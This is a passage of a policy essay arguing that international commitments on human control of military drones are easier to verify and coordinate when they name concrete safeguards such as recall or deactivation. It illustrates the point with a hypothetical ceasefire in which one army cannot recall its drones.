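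Without such policies, nobody outside an army can check a promise of "appropriate" human control. A recall command is easier to check, because a government could launch a drone on a test range, order it home and let visitors time the response. This would prove little, since the drone might fail to respond under jamming, and the next software update might remove the function. But the visitors would know what to look for, whereas with "appropriate human involvement" they would first have to agree with their hosts on what was appropriate.

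General wording also allows incompatible practices. For example, two allied armies might each have drones hunting fuel trucks on the same road when a ceasefire begins at noon. One army recalls its drones immediately, but the other has no way to recall its own, which keep searching until their batteries run out at 12.40. Both governments endorsed the same text on human control, and both believe they complied with it. If a truck explodes at 12.20, the enemy cannot tell whether a leftover drone hit it or someone deliberately broke the ceasefire, and may start firing again before anyone can explain.

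A clause that mentions deactivation as an example would not have prevented this, because the second army could still have chosen a different safeguard. But its allies would have had a reason to ask before the operation what that safeguard was and how it would work at noon. The wording would still have been flexible, and some governments had already accepted such wording when they endorsed the Political Declaration.
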